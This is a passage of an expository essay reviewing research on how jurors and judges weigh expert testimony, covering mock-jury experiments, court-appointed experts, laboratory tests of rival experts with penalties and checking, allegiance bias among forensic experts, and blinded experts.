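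Having no opposing expert can be worse. Lempert studied 13 complex jury trials, and Hans retells one in which several workers sued over asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos. The plaintiffs' expert testified that the disease gets steadily worse. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies, so the jury awarded damages on the assumption that every worker would become as ill as the sickest one. These jurors would have done better to distrust experts in general than to trust the only one they heard on the point.

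### Cross-examination and deliberation

Cross-examination can expose a weak study without a second expert. According to Kovera, questions from a scientifically informed lawyer helped jurors notice that a study had no control group, but did not help when a study failed to measure what it was supposed to measure or when a psychological test gave unreliable results. A missing control group may be easier to grasp because more people already know what a control group is. Hans cites a survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of one.

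*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) combined cross-examination with rival experts and let the jurors deliberate. The jurors were 192 students in 32 six-person juries. They listened to a mock trial in which a man sued a company, blaming his colon cancer on exposure to PCBs at work. Each side's expert described a study of PCBs in rats. The stronger study had a control group, realistic dosing and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and the weaker study had none of these. The plaintiff's expert had the stronger study in half of the trials and the company's expert had it in the other half, so general sympathy for one side could not explain the results.

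Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study. The jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after they deliberated.

| What the cross-examination covered | Strong expert: before, after | Weak expert: before, after |
|---|---|---|
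| Credentials and fees only | 4.64, 4.76 | 4.88, 4.36 |
| Credentials, fees and the study's flaws | 4.52, 5.07 | 4.45, 3.52 |

Just after hearing about the flaws, jurors still rated the two experts almost the same. During deliberation, their trust in the strong expert rose and their trust in the weak one fell. They had become more sensitive to the quality of each expert without becoming more sceptical of experts in general. An experiment that stopped before deliberation would have missed most of this change.

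The verdicts were less encouraging, since only 13 of the 32 juries reached the verdict that the stronger study supported. About a fifth could not agree within half an hour, and the remaining juries, also roughly 13, chose the verdict that the weaker study supported.

Inattention does not seem to have been the cause, since about 80% of the jurors' comments on the experts concerned the content of their testimony and only 14% concerned things like credentials and pay. But juries that spent relatively more time on credentials and pay were more likely to reach the sound verdict. Salerno and colleagues found that jurors who already favoured the strong expert were more persuasive when they added such points to their scientific arguments. The statistical evidence for this was borderline, and 32 juries is a small sample. The researchers had made the two experts' credentials and fees similar, so if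 the pattern is real, some jurors reached the sound verdict for reasons unrelated to the quality of the science.

The lawyers in this experiment attacked only flawed methods, unlike the lawyers Kovera studied. Salerno and colleagues' result therefore shows what cross-examination can do when the lawyer knows which study is bad, but not how jurors would cope with a confident attack on a good study.

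Some evidence from real trials also suggests that jurors focus on the science. Hans describes a study by Diamond and colleagues of 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors can submit questions to witnesses. Jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8% were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. Videotapes of the deliberations showed that the jurors who understood the evidence best tended to help the others and to have the most influence.

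### Training jurors before the trial

A court could also teach jurors about good and bad testimony before any expert appears. *Improving juror assessments of forensic testimony and its effects on decision-making* (2023) reports testing a training video on 641 adults. The video lasts four minutes and draws on US Justice Department guidelines for forensic experts, according to Clarke in *One Solution to Jurors Giving Too Much Weight to Improper Forensic Testimony*. Participants watched a mock trial in which testimony about a print from the crime scene either followed the guidelines or broke them. The improper testimony broke three guidelines, the researchers explain in *Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison* (FIU News).

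Jurors who had not seen the video gave high ratings to good and bad testimony alike. Those who had seen it rated the bad expert 0.52 standard deviations less credible than the good one and 0.67 less trustworthy, which are moderate differences. The video did not make jurors distrust forensic testimony in general, but it also did not change their ratings of the print evidence itself or their verdicts. Special instructions after the trial had no effect.

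Other experiments have also found that people can notice differences in the quality of evidence without deciding cases differently. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, jury-eligible adults could tell stronger expert testimony from weaker, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect the difference. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) gave short legal cases and summaries of research on false memories to people with and without doctorates. Both groups had more confidence in studies with about 1,000 participants than in studies with about 10, but the size of the study did not affect how guilty they thought the suspect was.

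Unchanged verdicts do not necessarily mean that the training failed. A juror may correctly give a fingerprint expert a lower rating and still convict because of the other evidence. A large study showing that false memories are common also provides little evidence about whether a particular witness has them. Still, training is meant to improve jurors' decisions, and better ratings are only indirect evidence that it does.

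### Experts appointed by the court

The US National Science Foundation (NSF, 1995), which funded a research project led by the psychologist Joel Cooper, reported that jurors thought less of experts who earned high fees and seemed to testify often, regardless of what they said. When experts used complex language, jurors relied more on credentials than on the validity of the testimony. Jurors might therefore welcome an expert whom neither side had hired, and perhaps trust such an expert too much.

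In *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991) tested this with 686 registered voters, who watched a filmed re-enactment of a rape trial. Of these, 540 deliberated as jurors and 146 were alternates who did not. The researchers varied three features of the expert testimony.

- Its subject was either rape trauma syndrome, a pattern of reactions seen in rape victims, or a polygraph (lie detector) test.
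- It was either adversarial, as when the parties call experts, or nonadversarial, from an expert appointed by the court.
- Its content was either one-sided or balanced.

Eight versions of the trial covered every combination of these features, and a control group saw a version with no expert. The researchers could therefore compare court-appointed experts with the parties' experts while holding the subject and the balance of the testimony constant.

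Jurors gave nonadversarial testimony no more weight than adversarial testimony. The court's involvement also did not make them see the trial as less fair or the judge as less competent, so the experiment gives judges little reason to fear that appointing an expert will look like taking sides.

Deliberating jurors responded less to the content of the expert's testimony when it was nonadversarial. Whether the testimony was balanced or one-sided made less difference to their impressions when the court had supplied the expert. Perhaps a contest between lawyers draws attention to the details of an expert's opinion and gives jurors more to argue about afterwards. Whatever the reason, jurors who take in less of what a neutral expert says may also be slower to notice when that expert is wrong. Brekke and colleagues did not test this directly, since they compared balanced with one-sided testimony,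 and either kind can be accurate or misleading.

Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, seem at first to have found the opposite. Their mock jurors heard a case about a person injured in a car accident, with a medical expert for each side. Some jurors also heard from a court-appointed medical expert who agreed with either the plaintiff or the defendant. The defendant was either an individual or a corporation. Jurors sided with the court's expert except when that expert favoured a corporation.

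The two experiments tested different things, which explains much of the conflict between their results. Brekke and colleagues compared testimony from a court's expert with similar testimony from the parties' experts, and found that court appointment alone added no weight. Cooper and Hall added a court's expert to two experts who already disagreed. This left two opinions against one, so jurors may have followed the majority as much as the neutral source. Adding a condition in which one of the parties hired the third expert would have helped to separate these explanations. The cases also differed. A medical opinion may do more to settle an injury claim than testimony about trauma or a polygraph does to settle a rape trial.

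Cooper and Hall attributed their results to heuristic processing, meaning that jurors relied on simple cues instead of working through the argument. If they were right, an expert's neutrality did not lead jurors to examine the testimony more closely in either experiment, which is worrying. The exception for corporations also shows that neutrality does not always overcome jurors' sympathies.

In one group of mock trials about eyewitnesses, a court-appointed expert on memory produced only scepticism about the eyewitnesses. An expert hired by the defence produced some sensitivity and no scepticism, and opposing experts had the largest effects on both. Opposing experts did much better here than in Levett and Kovera's study, possibly because the jurors had an easier job. An expert on memory gives jurors facts they can apply to a witness's story, such as which conditions lead to mistakes, while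 Levett and Kovera's jurors had to decide which of two experts was right about research methods.

### Comparing jurors with judges

If jurors struggle with experts, one alternative is to let judges decide. The best-known comparison of judges and juries is Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's 1966 book, *The American Jury*. They asked American judges presiding over jury trials to record how they would have decided the case. *The American Jury* covers about 3,500 criminal trials and a separate set of civil trials. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the criminal trials and 78% of the civil ones. Juries were more lenient than the judge in 19% of the criminal trials and harsher in 3%.

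Because judges and juries agree in 78% of trials, choosing one over the other would not affect most verdicts. The agreement rate is a weaker guide to how often either is right. Suppose every trial has two possible verdicts, one of them correct. Whenever judge and jury disagree, exactly one of them is right, so with disagreement in 22% of trials, their average accuracy is the share of trials in which both are right plus 11 percentage points. If both were right every time they agreed, their average accuracy would be 89%. But if both were right in 49% of trials and both wrong in 29%, they would still agree 78% of the time, with an average accuracy of only 60%.

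A judge and jury could plausibly make the same mistakes, especially when a case depends on science. They hear the same experts, and the lawyers may fail to point out flaws in the testimony. Hans acknowledges that judges also rely on many of the same mental shortcuts as jurors.

Hans also defends juries on the grounds that they disagree with judges about as often in simple cases as in complex ones. If difficult evidence led jurors to wrong verdicts, they should disagree with judges more often in the complex cases. This is a fair argument if judges can follow that evidence, but if they get lost in the same cases, the rate of disagreement might not rise. Lempert tried to avoid assessing juries only by whether judges agreed with them, so he rated how defensible the verdicts were in the 13 complex trials. He rated 11 of them as highly or moderately defensible, but the sample is small and the ratings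 were his own judgements.

In a small Australian experiment that compared the two groups more directly, 25 magistrates (judges in the lower courts) and 22 people eligible for jury service assessed an expert opinion of either high or low quality. Both groups found the high-quality opinion more persuasive. The magistrates were more sceptical overall, and when they could ask for more information, they asked for information relevant to the decision.

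This result is more hopeful than that of Kovera and McAuliff's study, in which American judges treated sound and flawed experiments alike. But the task was different, because the researchers here defined quality by features such as the expert's field, speciality, ability and trustworthiness, which are easier for an outsider to assess than a hidden flaw in an experiment. With 47 participants, the study also gives only a rough idea of how magistrates and jurors differ.

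Real courts may not provide the information that helped these participants. Martire and van Golde (2026), in *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence*, examined the reports and testimony of experts from several disciplines in an Australian criminal case. The evidence was generally detailed, but often included nothing about the experts' ability or consistency, and its information on other points tended to be brief or generic. One case cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that part of the problem is what experts tell the court, and that educating judges and jurors better would not fix this alone.

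### What mock trials leave out

Levett and Kovera's jurors read a transcript, which takes much less time than a trial and leaves out the experts' voices and manner. Reading may help people concentrate on the science, or it may make them care less about getting it right. Wiechert and colleagues' participants worked from even shorter written summaries, with no deliberation, no opposing arguments and no real consequences. The researchers warn that the results are not direct evidence of how jurors behave at trial.

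Salerno and colleagues' jurors moved so far after talking to each other that leaving out deliberation could matter a great deal. Hans and her collaborators found that deliberating about DNA evidence improved jurors' understanding, most among those with less formal education. Experiments on people who decide alone may therefore underestimate juries. Mock juries also have limits. Salerno and colleagues' jurors were students with an average age of 19, and they had half an hour to reach a verdict.

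A deeper problem is that mock trials have no correct verdict, because the defendant is fictional. Researchers can make one study better than another, and Salerno and colleagues call a verdict accurate when it matches the better one. This is a reasonable measure of how well jurors judge evidence, but the quality of a study's design doesn't determine whether its conclusion is true.

It also means that we can't tell from these experiments how much scepticism is too much. The New Jersey instruction cut convictions from 26% to 12% even when the police had followed good procedures. The instruction let more guilty people go free if the eyewitness was right, but it may have been an improvement if jurors had been too ready to believe eyewitnesses. To find out which, researchers would need an experiment in which they know the true answer and can count how often people reach it.

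## A laboratory test of rival experts, penalties for lying and checking

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, tested what listeners learn from two experts who want opposite things. They used maths problems because these, unlike mock trials, have correct answers. Some economists had argued that even a judge who knows little can learn the truth from two such experts.

### When opposed interests inform a judge

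In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985), Milgrom and Roberts worked out when this argument holds. In their model, the parties can hide evidence but cannot falsify it (Beniers, Dur and Swank, *Sequential Advocacy*, 2003).

Suppose a company has a study that scores the harm from its product from 0 to 10. A shrewd judge who knows about the study may not need to hear from anyone else. A company with a score of 0 would show the study, so silence means a score of at least 1. A company with a score of 1 would then show it too, to avoid looking worse than it is. The same reasoning applies to each score up to 9. Only a company with a score of 10 has nothing to gain by showing the study, so the judge can assume that any company that stays silent has a score of 10.

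A less shrewd judge learns only from the evidence that someone produces, and may take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. An opponent with a copy of the study solves this by producing it whenever the company would rather not. According to *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), this result requires that at least one party wants the judge to know the truth, whatever it is. Competition alone does not guarantee this, because two rival companies that sell the same drug may both prefer to keep quiet about its side effects.

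The argument also assumes that the party who would gain from revealing the evidence has it. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which this assumption fails. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any patient. Half of patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if it will probably work for them. Each company can let patients find out whether its own drug works for them but has no information about its rival's drug.

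If neither company reveals how well its own drug works, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one does, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%, because most patients learn that the revealing company's drug won't work for them. If both do, each sells to 34%. Both companies would be better off if both revealed the truth, but each does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If each company could reveal how well its rival's drug works, it would gain by doing so, and patients could learn about both drugs.

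The assumption that nobody can falsify evidence is an even bigger problem for expert testimony, since jurors often can't tell a true statement about toxicology from a false one. In 1998 the economist Hyun Song Shin showed that an adversarial procedure always beats a neutral inquiry when the evidence is fully verifiable. But, as Gentzkow and Kamenica note, Shin gave the two advocates two independent pieces of information and the neutral investigator only one. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) shows that the neutral inquiry is sometimes better when parties can misreport the facts but lose something by doing so.

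*Adversarial Decision Making* considers a court that must choose between two sides' interpretations of the same evidence. If the court can't reliably tell which interpretation fits better, each side has a reason to make its own more extreme. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win, but it benefits the side presenting it more if it does. The court's decisions end up biased as a result.

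### Why two advocates might search harder than one investigator

So far, the parties have started out with the evidence, but Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider how to get people to look for it. Evidence is hard to verify, so their decision-maker must base investigators' pay on the decision that follows rather than on the evidence they find. Beniers and colleagues explain why this makes it difficult to motivate one person to investigate both sides. If one investigator finds both evidence for a proposal and evidence against it, the two cancel out, and the investigator is no better off than if they had found nothing.

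Suppose there is a 40% chance of finding good evidence for a proposal, an independent 40% chance of finding good evidence against it, and each search takes $1,000 worth of effort. A neutral investigator earns a fee only if the evidence tips the decision for or against the proposal. An investigator who searches one side has a 40% chance of earning the fee. One who searches both sides earns it if exactly one search succeeds, which has a probability of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so it is worth doing only if the fee is at least $12,500. At that fee, the decision-maker would pay $6,000 on average.

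Two advocates would be cheaper. Each searches one side and earns a fee only if that side wins, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. An advocate who doesn't search cannot earn the fee, so a fee of about $4,170 is enough to make the search worthwhile. The two advocates together cost $2,000 on average. *Partisan Advocates* extends this work to contracts that reward the information itself, and finds that partisans are again cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

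The advantage of rival experts depends on how the decision-maker pays experts. A neutral expert who charges by the hour, or who wants to be right, may be willing to investigate both sides. More evidence is also useful only if the judge or jurors can tell how much weight to give it.

### Experts who are free to lie

Boudreau and McCubbins's listeners had a harder task than Milgrom and Roberts's judge, because the experts could lie. *Nothing But the Truth?* (2008), their earlier paper on the same experiments, reports that the participants were 324 adults taking undergraduate classes at a large public university. They had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a problem from the SAT, an American college admissions test. A correct answer earned 50 cents, a wrong answer lost 50 cents, and a blank cost nothing. Guessing therefore earned nothing on average, while someone who answered every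 problem and got 59% right would average 9 cents per problem.

A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenter chose two participants as experts for each problem and showed them the correct answer. Each expert then told the listeners to pick "a" or "b". One expert, the ally, gained 50 cents for each listener who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for each who got it wrong. The other, the opponent, had the opposite incentives. There were usually 11 listeners, so each expert could win or lose up to $5.50.

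The listeners knew that one expert was an ally and the other an opponent, but not which was which. The experts sat behind partitions, and the experimenter passed on their statements. Because the experts kept changing, they could not build reputations. Listeners therefore had almost none of the evidence on Goldman's list, such as credentials and track records.

In theory, listeners should ignore both experts. If one says "a" and the other says "b", listeners can't tell which is the ally. Agreement doesn't help either, because if both say "a", either the opponent has told the truth or the ally has lied, and neither had a reason to. Economists call such statements cheap talk because the speaker faces no penalty for lying.

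Boudreau and McCubbins then changed the rules in three ways. The first was a penalty of $1, $5 or $15 for any expert who lied. With the $15 penalty, the opponent does best by telling the truth, however the listeners respond. An opponent whose lie fools all 11 listeners earns $5.50 but pays $15, a net loss of $9.50. If the lie fools nobody, the opponent loses $20.50. An honest opponent loses at most $5.50, which happens when every listener gets the problem right.

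A lie can still be profitable when the penalty is smaller. For each listener the opponent turns from the right answer to the wrong one, the opponent gains 50 cents instead of losing 50, a difference of $1. A lie can therefore gain at most $11. With a $5 penalty, it is profitable if it turns at least six listeners, and with a $1 penalty, at least two.

The second change was to have the experimenter check the experts' statements before passing them on, and silently replace any false statement with the correct answer. The experimenter either always checked or checked only if a die landed on 1, 2 or 3. In some versions, an expert caught lying also paid a fine of $1 or $2.

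The third change let the experts argue. An expert who recommended an answer had to give a reason, either from a list of correct and incorrect reasons or in their own words. The experts could respond to each other over three rounds, and listeners then read a transcript. In one version, experts paid $1 each time they gave a reason.

The table shows the estimated average earnings per problem, in cents. Less skilled listeners had SAT maths scores below the median for the experiment, although some had outscored more than 80% of test-takers nationally. A problem counted as difficult if fewer than half of the control group got it right. The figures come from a statistical model, so a few are above the 50-cent maximum.

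| Rule | Less skilled listeners | More skilled listeners | Easy problems | Difficult problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Rival experts | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Rivals give reasons, free | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Rivals give reasons, $1 each time | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |
| $1 penalty for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| $5 penalty for lying | 34 | 34 | 50 | 34 |
| $15 penalty for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
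| 50% checking | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| 50% checking, $1 fine | 20 | 16 | 35 | 43 |
| 50% checking, $2 fine | 29 | 39 | 45 | 14 |
| Full checking | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Full checking, $1 fine | 37 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
| Full checking, $2 fine | 38 | 37 | 55 | 53 |

### What rival experts added

Less skilled listeners earned 7 cents per problem with rival experts and 9 cents alone, so hearing the experts did not help them. On difficult problems, listeners of all abilities did somewhat better with the experts, earning 13 cents instead of 2.

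According to Boudreau and McCubbins, rival experts helped because opponents unexpectedly told the truth some of the time, even though it cost them money. When both experts gave the same answer, listeners seem to have assumed it was correct. It nearly always was, because both experts lied at the same time on only two occasions. Hearing two true statements raised the chance of a correct answer by 37 percentage points.

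The earlier paper concludes that competition between experts improves decisions, while the later one concludes that competition by itself is not particularly helpful. The later conclusion fits the results better. Across all problems, the effect of rival experts on earnings was too small to distinguish from zero, and the gains came from cases where the experts agreed. Listeners benefited when opponents chose not to compete. AI debaters do not have that option, and experts in a lawsuit have little reason to take it.

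### Why reasons helped mainly on easy problems

Less skilled listeners earned 27 cents when the experts could exchange reasons for free, compared with 7 cents when the experts only stated their answers. The ally always told the truth and the opponent always lied, so the gain did not come from more honest experts. Listeners must have learned something from the reasons themselves.

Nearly all of the improvement came on easy problems, where earnings rose from 25 to 45 cents. Suppose a problem asks for the original price of a shirt that costs $40 after a 20% discount. The opponent says $48, because that is $40 plus 20%. The ally says $50, and points out that taking 20% off $48 leaves $38.40. A listener who could not have solved the problem in a minute can still check that calculation and see who is right.

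On difficult problems, listeners earned 12 cents when the experts gave reasons and 13 when they did not. Boudreau and McCubbins think that most listeners probably could not follow the arguments, or that the experts just accused each other of lying. Because experts who gave reasons never agreed, listeners could no longer rely on matching answers, so the reasons may still have had some value. But hearing the experts argue gave listeners no extra help on the problems where they most needed it. Levett and Kovera's mock jurors had a similar problem when one expert criticised another's research methods.

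Boudreau and McCubbins also say that exchanging reasons closed the gap between less skilled and more skilled listeners, but their estimates give little support for this. The gap was 7 cents when the experts gave reasons for free, the same as when listeners worked alone, because both groups gained 18 cents. The researchers count the gap as closed because their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero. The evidence that the $5 and $15 penalties closed the gap is stronger, since they left gaps of 0 and 1 cent.

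### Penalties and checking

The $15 penalty raised less skilled listeners' earnings to 35 cents, which is what someone would earn by answering every problem and getting 85% right. That result may be close to the best researchers can expect in a laboratory. Boudreau and McCubbins mention an earlier experiment in which participants earned money for predicting "heads" however the coin landed, yet only 86% of their predictions were heads.

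Small penalties worked surprisingly well. Rival experts who faced a $1 penalty for lying were 41 percentage points more likely to tell the truth than those who faced none, and with a $15 penalty the difference was 44 points. Perhaps some participants were reluctant to break a rule against lying, even if a lie might have paid. A small penalty may not have the same effect on a professional witness, whose fees and future work may depend on the testimony.

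Full checking worked differently because it controlled what listeners heard, whatever the experts said. Without a fine, it did not make experts significantly more honest, which makes sense because lying carried no penalty. Listeners still heard the correct answer twice and earned 38 cents on difficult problems. When Boudreau and McCubbins added a $2 fine, every expert told the truth.

Listeners did not always take advantage of full checking. Less skilled listeners earned only 26 cents, although they could have earned 50 by repeating what they heard. Most had answered every question correctly on a quiz about the rules. In conversations afterwards, participants who had behaved oddly said they had been bored, made a mistake or wanted to see what would happen.

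The results for 50% checking are hard to believe. Without a fine, listeners lost 9 cents on each difficult problem, which is worse than guessing. A $1 fine raised their earnings to 43 cents, but a $2 fine, which should deter lying at least as well, raised them to only 14 cents. Listeners could also easily have done better by trusting the experts when they agreed and working alone when they disagreed, because a check always left them with two matching answers. With a check half the time, this strategy would earn about 50 cents on half of the difficult problems and 2 cents on the rest, for an average of 26 cents.

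Some listeners may have believed lies because they assumed that the experimenter had checked them. Chance could also explain much of the result, because the analysis of experts' honesty covers only 492 statements under a dozen sets of rules, or about 20 problems for each set. A few unlucky rolls of the die could greatly change the figure for difficult problems.

The estimates by skill do not fit well with the estimates by difficulty, either. The control group's figures imply that about three-fifths of the problems were difficult. With the same mix, listeners with 50% checking should have averaged about 14 cents, but the estimates for the two skill groups are 32 and 29 cents.

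No single figure in the table deserves much weight, but the pattern is consistent across several rules. On difficult problems, all three penalties and all three versions of full checking gave listeners between 34 and 53 cents. Rival experts gave them only 12 or 13 cents, with or without reasons.

### How close a court can come to these rules

Boudreau and McCubbins compare checking to cross-examination, but full checking was a much stronger aid. The experimenter knew the correct answer and replaced every false statement before listeners heard it. A cross-examining lawyer usually can't prove the correct answer and can only give jurors reasons to doubt a statement they have already heard. Cross-examination is more like the exchange of reasons, which added nothing on difficult problems.

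The penalties also depended on an experimenter who knew the answer and could fine every liar. A court would first have to establish that the expert had knowingly said something false. If it could easily do that, it would have less need for the expert. The threat of being caught is most realistic for claims that someone can check later, or for a few claims that the court chooses to investigate thoroughly.

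Boudreau and McCubbins argue that reformers should strengthen adversarial procedures and need not replace them with a court-led system. Their experiment can't settle this, because none of the groups heard from a neutral expert, but it suggests that the safeguards around rival experts matter more than the rivalry. Listeners might have done just as well with one honest expert as with two rivals whom the experimenter had checked.

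The experiment also covers only deliberate lies, because its experts had seen the correct answer. A penalty could discourage them from lying, but a toxicologist who mistakenly believes that a chemical is harmless would not expect to be penalized for saying so.

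## Bias toward the hiring side, one-sided expertise and blinded experts

Penalties for lying also don't deter experts who sincerely reach conclusions that favor the side that hired them. Psychologists call this the allegiance effect. It is hard to measure in real trials because lawyers choose their own experts. If a prosecution expert finds a defendant dangerous, working for the prosecution may have swayed the expert, or the prosecutor may have picked someone who finds most defendants dangerous.

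### An experiment with a pretend employer

Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues first studied real trials of sex offenders, where experts for each side had scored the same person's risk of reoffending. Prosecution experts tended to give higher scores than defence experts, although experts using the same instruments outside court usually agree closely. According to the researchers' project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, this strongly suggested an allegiance effect but could not prove one.

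Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, therefore hired the experts themselves. They offered 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a free two-day workshop on the instruments, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. In exchange, the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of case files. Weeks later they returned and met a lawyer, who pretended to hire them for either the prosecution or the defence and hinted at more paid work to come. They were paid $400 and the meeting lasted 15 minutes, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. Of the 118 experts, 108 scored files, and all of them received the same four.

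They used two instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) has 20 items, such as lack of remorse, each worth up to two points. The Static-99R relies mostly on facts like the offender's age and previous convictions.

Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores on both the PCL-R and the Static-99R. On the PCL-R, the average gap was about three points for three of the four offenders, and the fourth scored too low to leave much room for one. The gaps on the Static-99R were smaller, which makes sense because it calls for less subjective judgement, according to a Palo Alto University article on PCL-R training.

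The largest gap between prosecution and defence experts' scores for a single offender, on either instrument, was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score that offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

*Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports that, for the three offenders with clear effects, more than a quarter of the opposing pairs of experts differed by over six PCL-R points in the expected direction. According to the article, chance would produce such a gap only 2% of the time, which looks too low because both scores contain error. With a standard error of three points in each score, the figure would be about 8%, still far less than a quarter.

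Murrie and colleagues assigned the experts to sides at random, so neither side could pick friendly ones. With 108 experts, random assignment was unlikely to give one side much harsher scorers than the other. Everyone also read the same files, so the gap in scores must have come from what happened after the pretend hiring.

The experiment does not show which part of the hiring mattered. The experts had a client, a conversation with its lawyer and a hope of future fees, and any of these could have influenced them. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) still describes the mechanism as unclear. Money may not be necessary, since *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing a partisan role is enough to change how people in the legal system interpret evidence. Murrie and colleagues also had no neutral group, so we can't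 tell whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.

Not every expert showed the bias, but few seem to have recognised it in themselves. In follow-up surveys, all the participants agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought they were relatively free of it themselves. Those in the public sector thought private practitioners were the most vulnerable, while older clinicians suspected younger ones. A lawyer who asks an expert about bias in cross-examination will therefore learn very little from a sincere denial.

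The effect may be weaker when the evidence leaves less room for interpretation. In a later experiment, experts assessed a police interview with a child. They favoured the hiring side only when the interviewer had not asked very suggestive questions. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises this study, but its headline reverses the result.

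### Choosing experts and bending them

Partisan testimony therefore has two sources, and the legal scholar Christopher Robertson argues that courts need to deal with both. In *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* (2014), he points out that a competent lawyer rarely needs to try several experts, because their past cases, publications and reputations show which side they tend to favour. He cites research finding that only 21% of doctors who often testify about brain injuries at birth divided their cases roughly evenly between plaintiffs and defendants.

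The way each side selects its expert can mislead jurors even if every expert is honest and nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 90 of the 100 specialists in a field think a drug is safe and 10 think it is dangerous. Each side hires one who agrees with it, so the jury sees one expert against one and may conclude that the field is evenly split.

In real cases, the two sources of bias are often impossible to tell apart. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) cites a study of X-rays from asbestos lawsuits. Radiologists hired by the plaintiffs' lawyers had found abnormalities 95.9% of the time, while supposedly independent reviewers found them 4.5% of the time. The plaintiffs' lawyers may have chosen radiologists who tended to see disease, or the radiologists may have learned what the lawyers wanted. The reviewers may not have been neutral either, because the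 study was done for defence lawyers.

Similarly, a survey of 109 experts who assess sex offenders found that those who usually worked for the defence preferred ways of reporting Static-99R scores that made the risk sound as low as possible. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* presents this as apparent allegiance, but nobody assigned these experts to sides, so the defence could also have attracted or chosen experts who already had these preferences. Either way, two experts can agree on a score and still give a jury very different impressions of the risk.

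The two sources of bias need different remedies. Hiding the client's identity does not help if the lawyer has picked an expert who would say the same thing to anyone. Picking experts at random prevents this, but they can still adjust their opinions if they find out who is paying.

### When only the prosecution has an expert

In many criminal trials, only the prosecution has an expert, so jurors have no rival expert to give them a reason to question the testimony. In *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, Garrett and Neufeld (2009) studied the trials of innocent people whom DNA tests later cleared. They reviewed the 137 trials in which the prosecution had called a forensic analyst and a transcript was available. In 82 of them, or 60%, a prosecution analyst gave invalid testimony, meaning a conclusion that misstated the data or had no data to support it. The invalid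 testimony came from 72 analysts in 25 states, so a few rogue witnesses cannot explain it.

Gary Dotson's rape trial in 1979 shows how this can happen even when the laboratory's method is sound. An analyst testified that the semen came from a man with type B blood, which Dotson and only 11% of white people have. But the victim also had type B blood, and her fluids in the sample could have hidden the man's type, so any man could have left the semen. The jurors heard 11% when the correct figure was 100%, and they had no way to know what the analyst had left out.

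Other mistakes were simpler. At Perry Mitchell's trial, the semen came from someone in a group that makes up 35% of the population. The analyst halved this to 17.5%, apparently to count only men, even though 35% of men are also in the group. In Timothy Durham's case, an analyst said that about 5% of people had hair of a certain reddish-yellow hue, but nobody had collected data on how common that hue was.

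Defence experts testified in only 19 trials. They gave valid testimony in all 19 and often pointed out flaws in what the prosecution's analysts had said. Defence lawyers rarely cross-examined analysts about invalid claims, and rarely did so effectively. Courts often refuse to pay for an expert when the defendant cannot afford one, and a lawyer without an expert may not know what to ask.

Challenges did not always work, either. Glen Woodall's lawyers asked the judge to exclude a chart containing another wrongly halved figure, but the judge left the matter to the jury. Gerald Davis's expert, who was paid $100, testified that the semen was certainly not Davis's, but the prosecution's analyst blamed bacteria for the results that should have excluded Davis. Davis was convicted, and West Virginia's highest court upheld the conviction.

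Garrett and Neufeld do not claim that invalid testimony caused these convictions, since almost all the trials included other evidence. They also warn that the sample is unusual, because it consists mostly of rape convictions from the 1980s and contains only wrongful ones. It therefore leaves out any trial in which a defence expert or a good cross-examination persuaded jurors to acquit an innocent person. The study shows that these safeguards can fail badly, but not how often they work.

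The study also can't show how much of the invalid testimony came from allegiance. Most of the analysts worked for police laboratories, and their mistakes usually hurt the defendant, but mistakes of that kind would probably be more common in any sample of wrongful convictions. Garrett and Neufeld had commitments too, since both had represented some of the people in the study and Neufeld co-founded the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners. The students who double-checked their classifications could see what the two had decided. But Garrett and Neufeld put the transcripts online, so anyone who doubts the results can read them.

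### How a blinded expert would work

Robertson (2010), in *Blind Expertise*, proposes using blinded experts, who do not know which side asked for their opinion. The idea comes from medical research, where doctors in a blinded trial do not know which patients received the real drug. Blinding an expert takes five steps, which the Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts* describes from the lawyer's point of view.

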